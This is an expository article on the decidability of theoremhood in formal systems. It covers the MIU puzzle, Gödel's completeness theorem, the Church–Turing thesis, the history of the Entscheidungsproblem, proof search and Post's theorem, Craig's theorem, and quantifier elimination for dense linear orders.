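# Can a Mechanical Procedure Decide Every Formula? Decidability of Theoremhood in Formal Systems

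## Formal systems, theorems and the decision problem

In mathematical logic, a formal system is decidable if a mechanical procedure can sort its formulas into theorems and non-theorems. A *formal system* is a language with exact rules for forming formulas, together with axioms and rules of inference. A *theorem* is a formula that can be derived from the axioms by those rules in finitely many steps. A *decision procedure* takes any formula, always halts, and correctly determines whether the formula is a theorem.

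A mechanical procedure can decide whether any given formula is a theorem in some systems, including propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") and arithmetic with addition but not multiplication. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists for first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". There is also none for any consistent axiomatized theory that contains a little arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. David Hilbert's school in Göttingen had hoped in the 1920s for a single method that would cover all of mathematics. Computer scientists now work instead with many algorithms that each decide some part of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* recounts.

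Much confusion about these results comes from conflating three properties of a formula: being provable in a given system, being true under every interpretation, and being true of the ordinary whole numbers. A procedure that decides one of these need not decide another.

### A small system with a decision procedure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a formal system must have an algorithm that recognises its axioms and another that recognises whether a rule of inference has been applied correctly. A *proof* is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. With the two algorithms, a clerk who knows nothing about the subject can check a proof line by line. But they do not guarantee that the clerk can find a proof or determine that none exists.

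Douglas Hofstadter introduced a toy example, the MIU system, in the first chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Its alphabet has three symbols, M, I and U, and any finite string of them is a well-formed formula. The only axiom is MI. There are four rules, in which x and y stand for any strings, including the empty one:

1. From xI, derive xIU. (A string that ends in I may take a U at its end.)
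2. From Mx, derive Mxx. (Whatever follows the M may be doubled.)
3. From xIIIy, derive xUy. (Three I's in a row may become a U.)
4. From xUUy, derive xy. (Two U's in a row may go.)

MIUI is a theorem. One derivation is MI, MII, MIIII, MIIIIIIII, MIIIIIIIIU, MIIIIIUU, MIIIII, MIUI. Although MIUI has only four symbols, the derivation passes through a string of ten, because some rules lengthen strings and others shorten them. Hofstadter's puzzle was whether MU is a theorem, and for the same reason, a player who has tried every short derivation without success cannot conclude that a longer one will also fail. Course notes from Loyola Marymount University point out that a naive program that derives theorems and waits for the wanted string would run forever.

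We can show that MU is not a theorem by counting I's. Rules 1 and 4 don't change the number of I's, rule 2 doubles it, and rule 3 reduces it by three. The axiom has one I, and neither doubling a number that is not divisible by three nor subtracting three from it produces a multiple of three. So no theorem has a number of I's divisible by three, but MU has zero, which is divisible by three. The rules also imply that every theorem starts with M and contains no other M.

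This argument rules some strings out, but a string that passes the count might still lack a derivation, and a decision procedure has to settle those strings too. *MATH 3TP3 Assignment #1 Solutions*, a set of university course solutions, proves that every string consisting of M followed by I's and U's has a derivation if its number of I's is not divisible by three. Replacing each U in such a string with III gives M followed by some number L of I's, where L is still not divisible by three. Rule 3 turns this back into the original string, so it is enough to derive M followed by L I's. Rule 2 alone gives strings with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 I's and so on. These powers of two alternately leave remainders 1 and 2 on division by three, so one of them is at least as large as L and exceeds it by a multiple of three. The surplus I's can then be removed three at a time. Rule 1 adds a U at the end, rule 3 turns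 the last three I's into another U, and rule 4 deletes the two U's.

For MUIU, L is 7. Four doublings give 16 I's, three rounds of removal leave 7, and turning the first three and the last three into U's gives MUIU.

A string is a theorem of the MIU system exactly when it is M followed by I's and U's and the number of I's is not divisible by three. Anyone can check this in one pass along the string, without searching for a derivation. The proof that the test is correct is an argument about the system in ordinary arithmetic, not a derivation using its four rules. The Lean community's *An MIU Decision Procedure in Lean* presents a project to prove the criterion in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

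Whether a string is a theorem depends on the system, and so does any test for theoremhood. The course solutions also consider a fifth rule, which derives MUxy from MUx and MUy. This rule makes MU a theorem. MUI and MUIIIII are both derivable, and the new rule joins them into MUIIIIII. Replacing the six I's with two U's gives MUUU, and deleting two U's gives MU. The fifth rule adds the I counts of the two strings, and here one plus five gives six, a multiple of three.

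### First-order logic and truth in a structure

Unlike MIU strings such as MUI, which have no meaning and so are neither true nor false, the formulas of first-order logic have meanings once they are given an interpretation. The language has variables (x, y, …), the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), the quantifiers ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there exists), and the equality sign. It also has symbols for the particular subject, such as 0 and + for arithmetic, or F for some property.

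This language has many equivalent sets of axioms and rules. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford use two rules: *modus ponens*, which derives χ from φ and φ → χ, and *generalisation*, which derives ∀x φ from φ. One axiom is ∀x (x = x). Others are patterns with infinitely many instances, but a machine can still check whether a given formula fits a pattern. According to the notes, a companion course uses a slightly different system with exactly the same theorems.

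An interpretation, or *structure*, consists of a domain of objects and a meaning for each symbol. The natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ordinary addition are one structure, and the fractions with their addition are another. The formula x + x = 7 is neither true nor false in either structure, because x is a *free variable*, one that no quantifier governs, and so has no fixed value. If x is given the value 3, the formula is false. Adding a quantifier gives ∃x (x + x = 7), which is a *sentence*, a formula without free variables. A sentence has a definite truth value in each structure, and this one is false in the natural numbers and true in the fractions. The rule of generalisation derives ∀x φ from φ, and the standard axioms allow φ to be derived from ∀x φ. A formula is therefore a theorem exactly when the sentence formed by putting "for all" in front of it, once for each free variable, is a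 theorem. This means that a procedure for deciding which sentences are theorems also decides which formulas are.

A sentence is *valid* if it is true in every structure, and *satisfiable* if it is true in at least one. A structure in which a sentence is true is a *model* of it. The sentence ∀x (Fx ∨ ¬Fx) is valid, whatever F means. The sentence ∃x Fx is satisfiable but not valid, because in some structures nothing has the property F. A sentence is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

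How far validity, truth and provability can come apart is visible in a single sentence of arithmetic:

∀x (0 + x = x)

It is true in the natural numbers but not valid, because a structure may give the symbols any meaning. If "+" means multiplication, then 0 + 5 is 0, not 5.

Whether the sentence is provable depends on the axioms. The weakest system of arithmetic that logicians usually consider in this context is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has seven axioms about zero, successor (the next number, written Sx), addition and multiplication. Its axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). These prove 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and every other single instance, but not the general sentence that 0 + x = x for every x. That sentence is false in a structure that adds two new objects, a and b, to the natural numbers. Each new object is its own successor, and adding an ordinary number to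 either one leaves it unchanged. For every x, old or new, x + a = b and x + b = a. Both addition axioms hold in this structure, and one can define multiplication so that the rest of Q holds too, but 0 + a is b rather than a. Since the rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood, Q cannot prove the general sentence.

Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order system, adds the principle of induction to Q: if a statement holds of 0, and holds of Sx whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Induction gives a short proof that 0 + x = x for every x. The first addition axiom gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + x = x, then 0 + Sx = S(0 + x) = Sx. This sentence is true in the natural numbers but not valid, and it is provable in Peano arithmetic but not in Q.

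Truth in the natural numbers is defined without reference to proofs. In *An Introduction to Godel's Theorems*, the logician Peter Smith imagines God setting down the number sequence and specifying how addition and multiplication work. This would be enough to make Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, true or false. Smith calls this picture "far too fanciful for comfort", and philosophers argue over what such a definite structure amounts to, but the mathematical definition of truth in a structure does not depend on settling that argument.

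### Two meanings of "complete"

Provability in pure logic, with no axioms about numbers or anything else, is a special case. Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that every valid formula of first-order logic is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) also gives his other form of the theorem, that every formula is either satisfiable or refutable, where "refutable" means that its negation is provable. The converse, that every provable formula is valid, is easier to prove because the axioms are valid and the rules preserve validity. So in first-order logic the provable formulas and the valid formulas are the same. This is a substantial discovery because validity concerns all structures, including infinite ones, while a proof is a finite list of symbols.

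This result is Gödel's completeness theorem, and "complete" here describes a proof system. Smith (2010) defines a proof system as complete if it contains a proof for every valid inference. The word has a different meaning for a *theory*, which is a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Notes from NYU illustrate the difference using propositional logic with just three basic statements, P, Q and R, and a complete proof system. The theory whose only axiom is ¬P is not complete, because it proves neither Q nor ¬Q. In the same proof system, the theory with the axioms ¬P, Q and ¬R is complete, because these axioms fix the truth value of every sentence built from P, Q and R.

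First-order logic without further axioms has a complete proof system but is an incomplete theory. The sentence ∃x ∃y ¬(x = y), which means that there are at least two things, is false in a domain of one object and true in larger ones, so neither it nor its negation is provable. Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 are about theories of arithmetic and do not contradict his completeness theorem of 1929.

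### Mechanical methods and the Church–Turing thesis

A decision procedure has to be mechanical, in an informal sense that predates computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such an *effective* method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it gives the result after finitely many steps if followed without error; a human being could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it demands no insight or ingenuity from that person. These conditions set no limit on the time or paper a method may use. The truth-table test for propositional logic, which tries every combination of true and false for the basic statements, therefore meets all four, even though the table is too long to finish by hand when there are many basic statements.

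A set of formulas is *decidable* if an effective method determines, for every formula, whether it belongs to the set. It is *semi-decidable* if an effective method outputs yes for every member and never for a non-member, but may run forever on non-members. If the naive MIU program derives strings systematically enough to miss none, it would halt on MUIU but run forever on MU. Such a program shows only that the theorems are semi-decidable, but counting I's shows that they are also decidable.

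One can show that a set is decidable by presenting a method that people can see is mechanical, but proving that no such method exists requires an exact definition that covers all possible methods. In the mid-1930s Church proposed two definitions, recursive functions and functions definable in his lambda calculus, a notation in which all calculation is repeated substitution. Turing proposed a third, based on an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. The three definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions of positive integers. The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that they also cover everything an effective method can compute.

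One side of this claim is an informal notion, so the claim can't be formally proved. Emil Post, another pioneer of the subject, called Church's version a "working hypothesis" and objected that Church had presented it as a definition. Church reported in a letter of November 1935 that Gödel found his proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel seems to have accepted it only after seeing Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating by rote. The agreement of such different definitions is also good evidence, though on its own it might only show that they all omit the same thing.

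A proof that no Turing machine decides a certain set does not depend on the Church–Turing thesis. This report uses the thesis only to extend the result from Turing machines to every method that a person could follow mechanically.

The word "undecidable" often causes confusion because logicians use it in two senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns. A set or theory is undecidable if it has no decision procedure, while a single sentence is called undecidable in a given theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. The better word for such a sentence is *independent*. In the theory with the axiom ¬P, the sentence Q is independent, yet the theory is decidable, because truth tables show that neither Q nor ¬Q follows from ¬P and the procedure correctly answers no to both. Undecidability in the first sense arises only when one program has to answer infinitely many questions.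 For a single sentence, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

The word "resolution" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks for an algorithm that "resolves" every formula is asking for a decision procedure, but in automated theorem proving, resolution is a particular rule of inference. A program that applies this rule to first-order logic may run forever on a formula that has no proof.

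### The decision problem up to 1935

In a lecture in Paris in 1900, Hilbert declared that it must be possible to settle every definite mathematical problem exactly, either with an answer or with a proof that no solution is possible. The tenth problem on the list he presented there asked for a decision procedure to determine whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. The general decision problem got its German name, *Entscheidungsproblem*, in the circle around Hilbert. Murawski (2005), in *Decidability vs. undecidability*, traces the word to a talk that Heinrich Behmann gave in Göttingen in 1921. Behmann called the method he sought a "philosophers' stone", with which mathematicians might hand over the proving of theorems to "mathematical laborers".

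Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann gave the classic statement of the decision problem in their 1928 textbook. They asked for a procedure that decides, in finitely many operations, whether a given logical expression is valid or, alternatively, whether it is satisfiable. The two versions are equivalent because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Church and Turing later asked about provability instead. In 1928 nobody knew whether this was the same problem, because it was still open whether Hilbert and Ackermann's axioms yield every valid formula, a question they posed in the same book. Gödel's completeness theorem showed a year later that they do, so in first-order logic a procedure that decides either validity or provability also decides the other.

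Hilbert and Ackermann called this "the main problem of mathematical logic", and they had a good technical reason, since a procedure for pure logic would also decide every theory with finitely many axioms. If the axioms are A₁ to Aₙ, a sentence B follows from them exactly when the single sentence (A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → B is provable in pure logic. Robinson arithmetic has seven axioms, so the procedure would have shown that ∀x (0 + x = x) does not follow from them, without anyone having to think up the objects a and b. Murawski notes that the argument does not cover theories with infinitely many axioms. Peano arithmetic is one, because its principle of induction supplies a separate axiom for each formula. For mathematics as a whole, Hilbert and Ackermann looked to second-order logic, which also quantifies over properties and relations. They wrote that a procedure for that logic would settle in principle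 whether any given mathematical proposition is provable.

A second reason for wanting a decision procedure was the discovery of paradoxes in set theory around 1900. Hilbert wanted proofs that the axioms of mathematics are consistent, and a decision procedure could determine whether they imply a contradiction.

By 1930 several logicians had found procedures for parts of first-order logic, and Hilbert and Ackermann wrote as if the rest would eventually follow. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, disagreed. He wrote in 1927 that nobody would ever find a general procedure, which he likened to the philosophers' stone, and that mathematics would become trivial if somebody did. G. H. Hardy told a Cambridge audience in 1928 that he did not expect there to be a system of rules for telling whether a formula is provable. He thought this fortunate, since with such rules "our activities as mathematicians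 would come to an end".

These arguments are weak, because an unwelcome consequence is no evidence of impossibility. The consequence might not even have followed, since a mechanical procedure may take a very long time. But the arguments reflect a strong intuition among working mathematicians that proof takes invention, and that no fixed set of rules could replace it.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 strengthened doubts that the decision problem could be solved, but did not settle it. They showed that no single axiom system of the usual kind proves or refutes every sentence of arithmetic. Turing's teacher Max Newman later explained, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that there might still have been a mechanical way to tell whether a given system proves a formula A, proves ¬A or proves neither. Jacques Herbrand wrote in 1931 that a solution seemed unlikely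 but that nobody had proved it impossible. Such a proof needed an exact definition of a mechanical method, which did not yet exist.

John von Neumann had stated the difficulty most precisely, in a paper he finished in 1925 and published in 1927. He too thought that a decision procedure would end mathematics as people then practised it, and he admitted that he had no idea how to prove that none exists. He also observed that we can keep constructing provable formulas for as long as we like, and so show that many formulas are provable, but that this never shows that a formula is *not* provable.

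## Searching through all proofs

The procedure behind von Neumann's observation works for every formal system. It goes through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves the given formula. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can be written as a finite string with a separating symbol between lines. A finite alphabet is enough even for first-order logic, which needs infinitely many variables, because x, x′, x″ and so on use only two symbols. A program can therefore generate every string of length one, then every string of length two, and so on. It splits each string into lines and checks whether they form a proof whose last line is the given formula. If they do, the program outputs yes and halts.

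In the MIU system, with a comma as the separator, the shortest proof of MUI is the string MI,MII,MIIII,MUI. It has 16 symbols, and the program checks more than 1.4 billion shorter strings before reaching it. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook that describes this kind of search, calls it "terribly inefficient". Practical provers use far more efficient search methods.

The program halts on every theorem, because a theorem has a proof of some finite length and the program checks only finitely many strings before reaching it. On a non-theorem, no string passes the check, so the program runs forever. The set of theorems of any formal system is therefore semi-decidable.

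We cannot tell from a long run without an answer whether the program will ever find one, as a simpler search shows. Suppose a program tries y = 1, 2, 3, … to find a number for which 61y² + 1 is a perfect square. It fails more than 226 million times before succeeding at y = 226,153,980. If we give it 4y² + 1 instead, it also fails at each of those earlier values, but it will never succeed, because 4y² is itself a square and no two positive squares differ by one.

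If a program could calculate, for every formula, a limit on how long a proof of it might have to be, we could search all proofs up to that limit and answer no if we found none. This would be a decision procedure, so no program can calculate these limits for an undecidable system. Conversely, any decision procedure lets a program calculate a limit. The program first finds out whether the formula is a theorem and, if it is, searches for a proof and measures its length.

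### Running two searches in turn

The proof search cannot confirm that a formula is *not* a theorem. *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (Post, 1944) proves that a set is decidable exactly when both the set and its complement (everything outside it) are semi-decidable. Adding a procedure that confirms non-theorems would therefore be enough to decide theoremhood. Post stated the result for sets of positive integers, but it also holds for sets of formulas because formulas can be numbered.

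The easy half of the proof starts with a decision procedure for a set. We can use it to write a program that halts with yes on members and runs forever on everything else. Swapping the two cases gives a program for the complement.

For the other half, suppose that one program halts on exactly the members and another on exactly the non-members. We can decide whether a formula is a member by alternating between the two programs, running each for one step at a time. Every formula is either in the set or outside it, so one of the programs eventually halts, and we can tell the answer from which one does. We need to alternate because if we waited for the first program to finish before starting the second, we might wait forever.

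Post's own proof alternates between two lists, one of the members and one of the non-members, and waits for the given number to appear. This is equivalent to using programs that semi-decide the two sets, because either kind of program can be turned into the other. Given a program that lists a set, we can semi-decide the set by waiting for an item to appear. Given a program that semi-decides a set, we can list the set by running the program on the first k strings for k steps each, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and listing every string on which it halts. We can't run it on each string until it halts, because it might run forever on the first one.

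Since a proof search can list the theorems of any formal system, a system is decidable exactly when some program can list its non-theorems. Listing them is easy for the MIU system, because a program can check every string's form and number of I's and list the strings that fail. Post described Hilbert's tenth problem in similar terms. A program can list all the polynomial equations that have whole-number solutions by trying whole numbers in turn, so only the equations without solutions are difficult.

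### Complete theories

A theory is *axiomatizable* if all its theorems follow from a set of axioms that a program can recognise. Robinson arithmetic and Peano arithmetic are both axiomatizable. Every complete axiomatizable theory is decidable. To decide a sentence A, a program checks each string in turn to see whether it is a proof of A or of ¬A. A complete theory proves one or the other, so the search always ends. If the program finds a proof of ¬A and the theory is consistent, A is not a theorem.

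This argument needs two small precautions. Completeness concerns sentences, so if a formula has free variables, the program must first put "for all" in front of it. In the natural numbers, for example, neither x + x = 6 nor its negation holds for every x, so a complete theory that is true of them proves neither formula. Inconsistent theories need separate treatment because they prove both A and ¬A, so the program might find a proof of ¬A first and wrongly print "no". Every sentence is a theorem of an inconsistent theory, so a program that always prints "yes" decides it.

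Turing (1936) used this argument in *On Computable Numbers* to explain how his theorem differs from Gödel's. If Gödel had shown the opposite, that for every formula either it or its negation is provable, then a machine that proves all provable formulas one after another would "sooner or later" reach one of the two, and this would solve the decision problem.

It also follows that any axiomatizable theory without a decision procedure is incomplete. If the search for a proof of A or ¬A ended for every sentence A, the theory would be decidable. The search must therefore run forever for some sentence, and that sentence is independent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses this to reach Gödel's incompleteness theorem by first showing that arithmetic is undecidable and then concluding that some sentence is independent of its axioms. The argument proves that an independent sentence exists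 without identifying one.

A complete theory can still be undecidable if no program can list its axioms. Janiczak (1950), in *A remark concerning decidability of complete theories*, showed that a complete theory is decidable if there are effective methods for recognising sentences, listing the axioms, checking each use of a rule, and forming the negation of a sentence. Janiczak obtained an undecidable complete theory using a construction due to Adolf Lindenbaum. The construction starts with a consistent theory, goes through all the sentences of its language one by one, and adds each sentence that does not contradict what is already there. The result is consistent, and it is complete because any sentence left out contradicts the others, so its negation follows from them. But there may be no mechanical way to tell whether a sentence contradicts the others. Some theories, including Robinson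 arithmetic, are *essentially undecidable*, meaning that they are consistent and have no decidable consistent extension in the same language. If the construction starts with one of these, the complete theory it produces is undecidable.

The converse fails too, since a decidable theory need not be complete, as with the propositional theory whose only axiom is ¬P. A first-order example is the theory of pure equality, whose only symbols are those of logic and the equality sign, and whose only axioms are those of logic. It neither proves nor refutes "there are at least two things", yet Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that it is decidable. A structure for this language is just a collection of objects, and sentences can describe only its size. A sentence with k quantifiers can compare at most k objects, so it cannot distinguish a domain of k objects from a larger one. So a program only has to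 check the sentence in domains of 1, 2, …, k objects, and the sentence is a theorem exactly when it is true in all of them. "There are at least two things" is false in a domain of one object, and its negation is false in a domain of two, so the program correctly answers no for both.

A richer example is the theory of algebraically closed fields. A *field* is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and it is algebraically closed if every polynomial containing an unknown has a root in the field, as in the complex numbers. The *characteristic* of a field is the smallest number of 1's that add up to 0, or zero if no number of them does. It is always zero or a prime. The axioms for algebraically closed fields don't specify the characteristic, so they neither prove nor refute 1 + 1 = 0, which is false in the complex numbers but true in fields of characteristic 2.

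The theory of algebraically closed fields becomes complete once further axioms fix the characteristic, as quantifier elimination shows. This makes the original theory decidable too. To decide a sentence A, a program searches for a proof of A from the original axioms. It also searches for a proof of ¬A with the characteristic fixed at 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, starting these searches one at a time while continuing the earlier ones. If A is not a theorem, it is false in some algebraically closed field. The complete theory for that field's characteristic then proves ¬A, and the program eventually finds the proof.

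### Searching for finite countermodels

In pure logic, a program can look for a different kind of evidence that a sentence is not a theorem: a *countermodel*, a structure in which the sentence is false. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every sentence that is not a theorem of first-order logic has a countermodel. Alternating between searching for a proof and searching for a countermodel still does not solve the decision problem, and *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* asks readers to explain why.

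The difficulty is that some countermodels are infinite. For any finite size, there are only finitely many structures to check. If the only symbol is a relation R between two objects, a structure with n objects is determined by whether R holds for each of the n² ordered pairs, so there are 2 structures with one object, 16 with two and 512 with three. A program can go through them all and check "for all" and "there exists" by trying every object. It cannot try every object in an infinite domain, and there are more infinite structures than any list could contain.

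A search restricted to finite structures still succeeds on many sentences. Take the claim that if everything bears R to something, then there is something to which everything bears R:

∀x ∃y R(x,y) → ∃y ∀x R(x,y)

With a single object, the sentence is true whether or not the object bears R to itself. With two objects, a and b, it is false in two of the 16 structures. In one of them, a and b bear R to each other, and neither bears R to itself. Each object then bears R to something, but no object has both objects bearing R to it. The program finds this countermodel almost at once and answers no. Swapping the two sides of the arrow gives a valid sentence, and the proof search ends instead.

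On other sentences neither search ends. Let S be the sentence that combines three conditions on R:

- Nothing bears R to itself: ∀x ¬R(x,x).
- R is transitive: ∀x ∀y ∀z ((R(x,y) ∧ R(y,z)) → R(x,z)).
- Everything bears R to something: ∀x ∃y R(x,y).

Cohen (2006), in *Properties of Relations and Infinite Domains*, points out that "less than" on the positive integers meets all three conditions, and shows that no relation on a finite domain does. Any object in the domain must bear R to something other than itself, so there has to be a second object. The second must also bear R to something other than itself. This cannot be the first object, because transitivity would then make the first bear R to itself. So there has to be a third object, and the same reasoning leads to a fourth, and so on without end.

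The formula ¬S is false in the positive integers with "less than", so it is not valid and has no proof. But it is true in every finite structure, so it has no finite countermodel. The program therefore tries longer and longer strings and larger and larger structures, and never halts. We know that ¬S has no proof only because we reasoned about infinite structures, which this program never checks.

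We could build the correct answer for ¬S into the program as an exception. More generally, for any finite list of sentences, there is a program that correctly determines which are theorems by looking up the answers in a table. There are 1,024 ways to fill in a table for ten sentences with yes and no, and one of them is right, even if nobody knows which. Post gave a similar proof that every finite set is decidable, using a procedure that compares the input with each member. He added in a footnote that only the existence of the procedure matters here, and that whether we can discover the members from a definition of the set is a separate question.

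A table could therefore repair any procedure that fails on only finitely many sentences, but the search for proofs and finite countermodels fails on infinitely many. If B is any sentence that is true in the positive integers with "less than", then ¬(S ∧ B) is not valid, and all its countermodels are infinite. Searching for some other kind of evidence that a sentence is not a theorem would not solve the problem either. If a program could always find such evidence for every non-theorem, first-order logic would be decidable, and Church and Turing proved that it is not.

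Some weaker logics avoid this difficulty. A logic has the *finite model property* if every formula that is not a theorem has a finite countermodel in which all the theorems hold. *Computability and Complexity*, a chapter of a textbook by Patrick Blackburn, Maarten de Rijke and Yde Venema, proves that a modal logic with this property is decidable if it has finitely many axioms. Modal logics add □ ("necessarily") and ◇ ("possibly") to propositional logic. Their formulas are true or false at the points of a *frame*, a set of points joined by arrows. The formula □p is true at a point if p is true at every point that an arrow from it leads to.

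The axioms determine which frames are allowed. The modal logic S4 has the axioms □p → p and □p → □□p. The first holds in a frame under every assignment of truth values to p exactly when every point has an arrow to itself. The second does so exactly when the arrows are transitive. To decide whether a formula is a theorem, we run two searches in parallel. One goes through all proofs. The other goes through all finite frames, discards those in which an axiom fails, and tests the formula in the rest. For p → □p, the second search finds a counterexample with two points. Each point has an arrow to itself, the first also has an arrow to the second, and p is true only at the first.

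In S4 and several similar logics, a program can decide whether a formula is a theorem without searching through proofs. Given any countermodel, one can merge all the points that match in the truth value of every part of the formula. A formula of length n has at most n parts, so at most 2ⁿ points remain, and with a suitable choice of arrows the result is still a countermodel. A program can therefore check every allowed frame with up to 2ⁿ points and answer yes if it finds no countermodel. Some decidable logics lack the finite model property and need other methods.

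The requirement of finitely many axioms is essential. Alasdair Urquhart found an undecidable modal logic that has the finite model property and a set of axioms that a program can recognise, and asked whether any such logic includes S4. Kracht constructed one in *A solution to a problem of Urquhart*. The construction starts with a set X of numbers that is semi-decidable but not decidable, which Post had proved to exist. Kracht assigns a finite frame to each number and, for every n in X, adds an axiom that excludes the nth frame. A formula that describes the nth frame is then consistent with the logic exactly when n is not in X, so a decision procedure for the logic would also decide X. The search for countermodels fails because no program can determine, for every n, whether one of the infinitely many axioms excludes the nth frame.

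### Craig's theorem

The axioms in Kracht's construction seem to break the rule that a program must be able to recognise the axioms of a formal system. A program can list them by listing X, but to recognise them it would have to decide X. William Craig showed in 1953 how to get around this. Craig's theorem states that every semi-decidable theory is axiomatizable, so if a program can list a theory's theorems, the theory also has a set of axioms that a program can recognise.

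Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, gives a short proof. Suppose a program lists the theorems as F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Each Fₙ is replaced by an axiom consisting of n + 1 copies of Fₙ joined by "and". If F₂ is 0 = 0, for example, the corresponding axiom is 0 = 0 ∧ 0 = 0 ∧ 0 = 0. Repeating a sentence does not change its logical content, so the new axioms have the same consequences as the old list.

A program can recognise the new axioms because the number of copies determines how far down the list it must look. Given three copies of a sentence B, it runs the list as far as F₂ and checks whether F₂ is B. If not, the program can answer no without searching further, even if B appears later in the list. Some sentences can be read in more than one way, since two copies of B are also one copy of B ∧ B, but there are only finitely many readings to check. The same method works for Kracht's axioms.

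In *Degrees of formal systems*, Shoenfield states Craig's theorem as an equivalence: a theory is axiomatizable if and only if it is semi-decidable. The search through all proofs shows that every axiomatizable theory is semi-decidable, and Craig proved the converse. Craig's theorem does not make any theory decidable, because it provides a test for axioms and not for theorems.

Some philosophers of science hoped to use the theorem to remove unobservable things such as electrons from scientific theories. The observable consequences of an axiomatized theory form a semi-decidable set, so they have recognisable axioms of their own that don't refer to electrons. Ketland reports that few people have adopted this idea. Hartry Field called it "bizarre trickery", because the new axioms do not explain the phenomena by a small number of basic principles. They are only the original theory's observable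 consequences, each repeated some number of times, and generating them requires the original theory.

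## Procedures that settle every sentence of a theory

Searching for a proof of A or of ¬A decides any sentence A of a complete axiomatizable theory, but this helps only once someone has shown that the theory is complete. Logicians have often shown this by finding a procedure that simplifies any sentence in steps until it is plainly true or false. Such a procedure also decides the theory without searching through proofs.

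### Truth tables

Propositional logic is the easiest case. The truth of a formula depends only on which of its basic statements are true, so a program can check all 2ⁿ cases for a formula with n basic statements. For example, (P → Q) ∨ (Q → P) has four cases. A conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. If P and Q are both true or both false, both conditionals are true. If only one of P and Q is true, one conditional is false and the other is true. The whole formula is true in every case, so it is valid. P → Q on its own is not valid, because it is false when P is true and Q is false.

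Truth tables decide validity, but showing that they also decide theoremhood takes a separate argument. As in first-order logic, the axioms are valid and the rules preserve validity, so every theorem passes the truth-table test. In 1921 Post proved that, conversely, every formula that passes the test has a proof in the propositional part of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's system of logic.

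With quantifiers over an infinite domain, "for all x" covers infinitely many cases, and no table can list them.

### Quantifier elimination

*Quantifier elimination* avoids the infinitely many cases by rewriting a formula as an equivalent one without quantifiers. According to Murawski, the method began with Löwenheim in 1915, and Thoralf Skolem (1919) and C. H. Langford (1927) used it in its developed form. Alfred Tarski gave it its name and studied it intensively with students in a seminar at Warsaw University from 1927 to 1929. The usual procedure is:

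1. Replace every ∀x φ with ¬∃x ¬φ, so that ∃ is the only quantifier.
2. Pick a quantifier ∃x that has no other quantifier inside it, and rewrite the formula after it as a series of conjunctions joined by "or".
3. Give each conjunction its own quantifier, since ∃x (A ∨ B) is equivalent to ∃x A ∨ ∃x B.
4. Replace each ∃x (conjunction) with an equivalent formula that does not contain x.
5. Repeat until no quantifiers remain. A sentence then has no variables left, and a program can evaluate it.

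Only steps 4 and 5 depend on the theory. One example is the theory of *dense linear orders without endpoints*, whose only symbol besides equality and those of logic is <. Under its axioms, < orders all objects in a single line, with another object between any two and no first or last object. The fractions and the real numbers, each in their usual order, are both models.

In this theory ¬(x < y) is equivalent to x = y ∨ y < x, and ¬(x = y) to x < y ∨ y < x. We can therefore remove all negations before step 4. In each conjunction, we drop x = x, and if x < x occurs, the whole conjunction is false. If the conjunction contains x = y, we delete the quantifier and write y for x throughout. Any part that does not mention x can move outside the quantifier. What remains is a set of lower bounds and upper bounds on x, and some x satisfies them all exactly when every lower bound is less than every upper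 bound:

∃x (a₁ < x ∧ … ∧ aₘ < x ∧ x < b₁ ∧ … ∧ x < bₙ) ⇔ aᵢ < bⱼ for every i and j

If such an x exists, every aᵢ is less than every bⱼ, because x lies between them. Conversely, if every aᵢ is less than every bⱼ, there is an object between the largest aᵢ and the smallest bⱼ, because the order is dense. If x has only lower bounds or only upper bounds, a suitable x exists because the order has no endpoints, and we write "true".

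As an example, take the sentence that every object has an immediate predecessor, a smaller object with nothing in between:

∀x ∃y (y < x ∧ ¬∃z (y < z ∧ z < x))

The innermost quantifier is ∃z. The only lower bound on z is y and the only upper bound is x, so ∃z (y < z ∧ z < x) becomes y < x. This leaves ∀x ∃y (y < x ∧ ¬(y < x)). We can see at once that the part in brackets is a contradiction, but the procedure simply continues. It replaces ¬(y < x) with y = x ∨ x < y and separates the two cases:

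∃y (y < x ∧ y = x) ∨ ∃y (y < x ∧ x < y)

In the first case, substituting x for y gives x < x. In the second, x is both the lower and the upper bound on y, which again gives x < x. Since x < x is always false, the original sentence is false. The same sentence is true of the integers, whose order is not dense.

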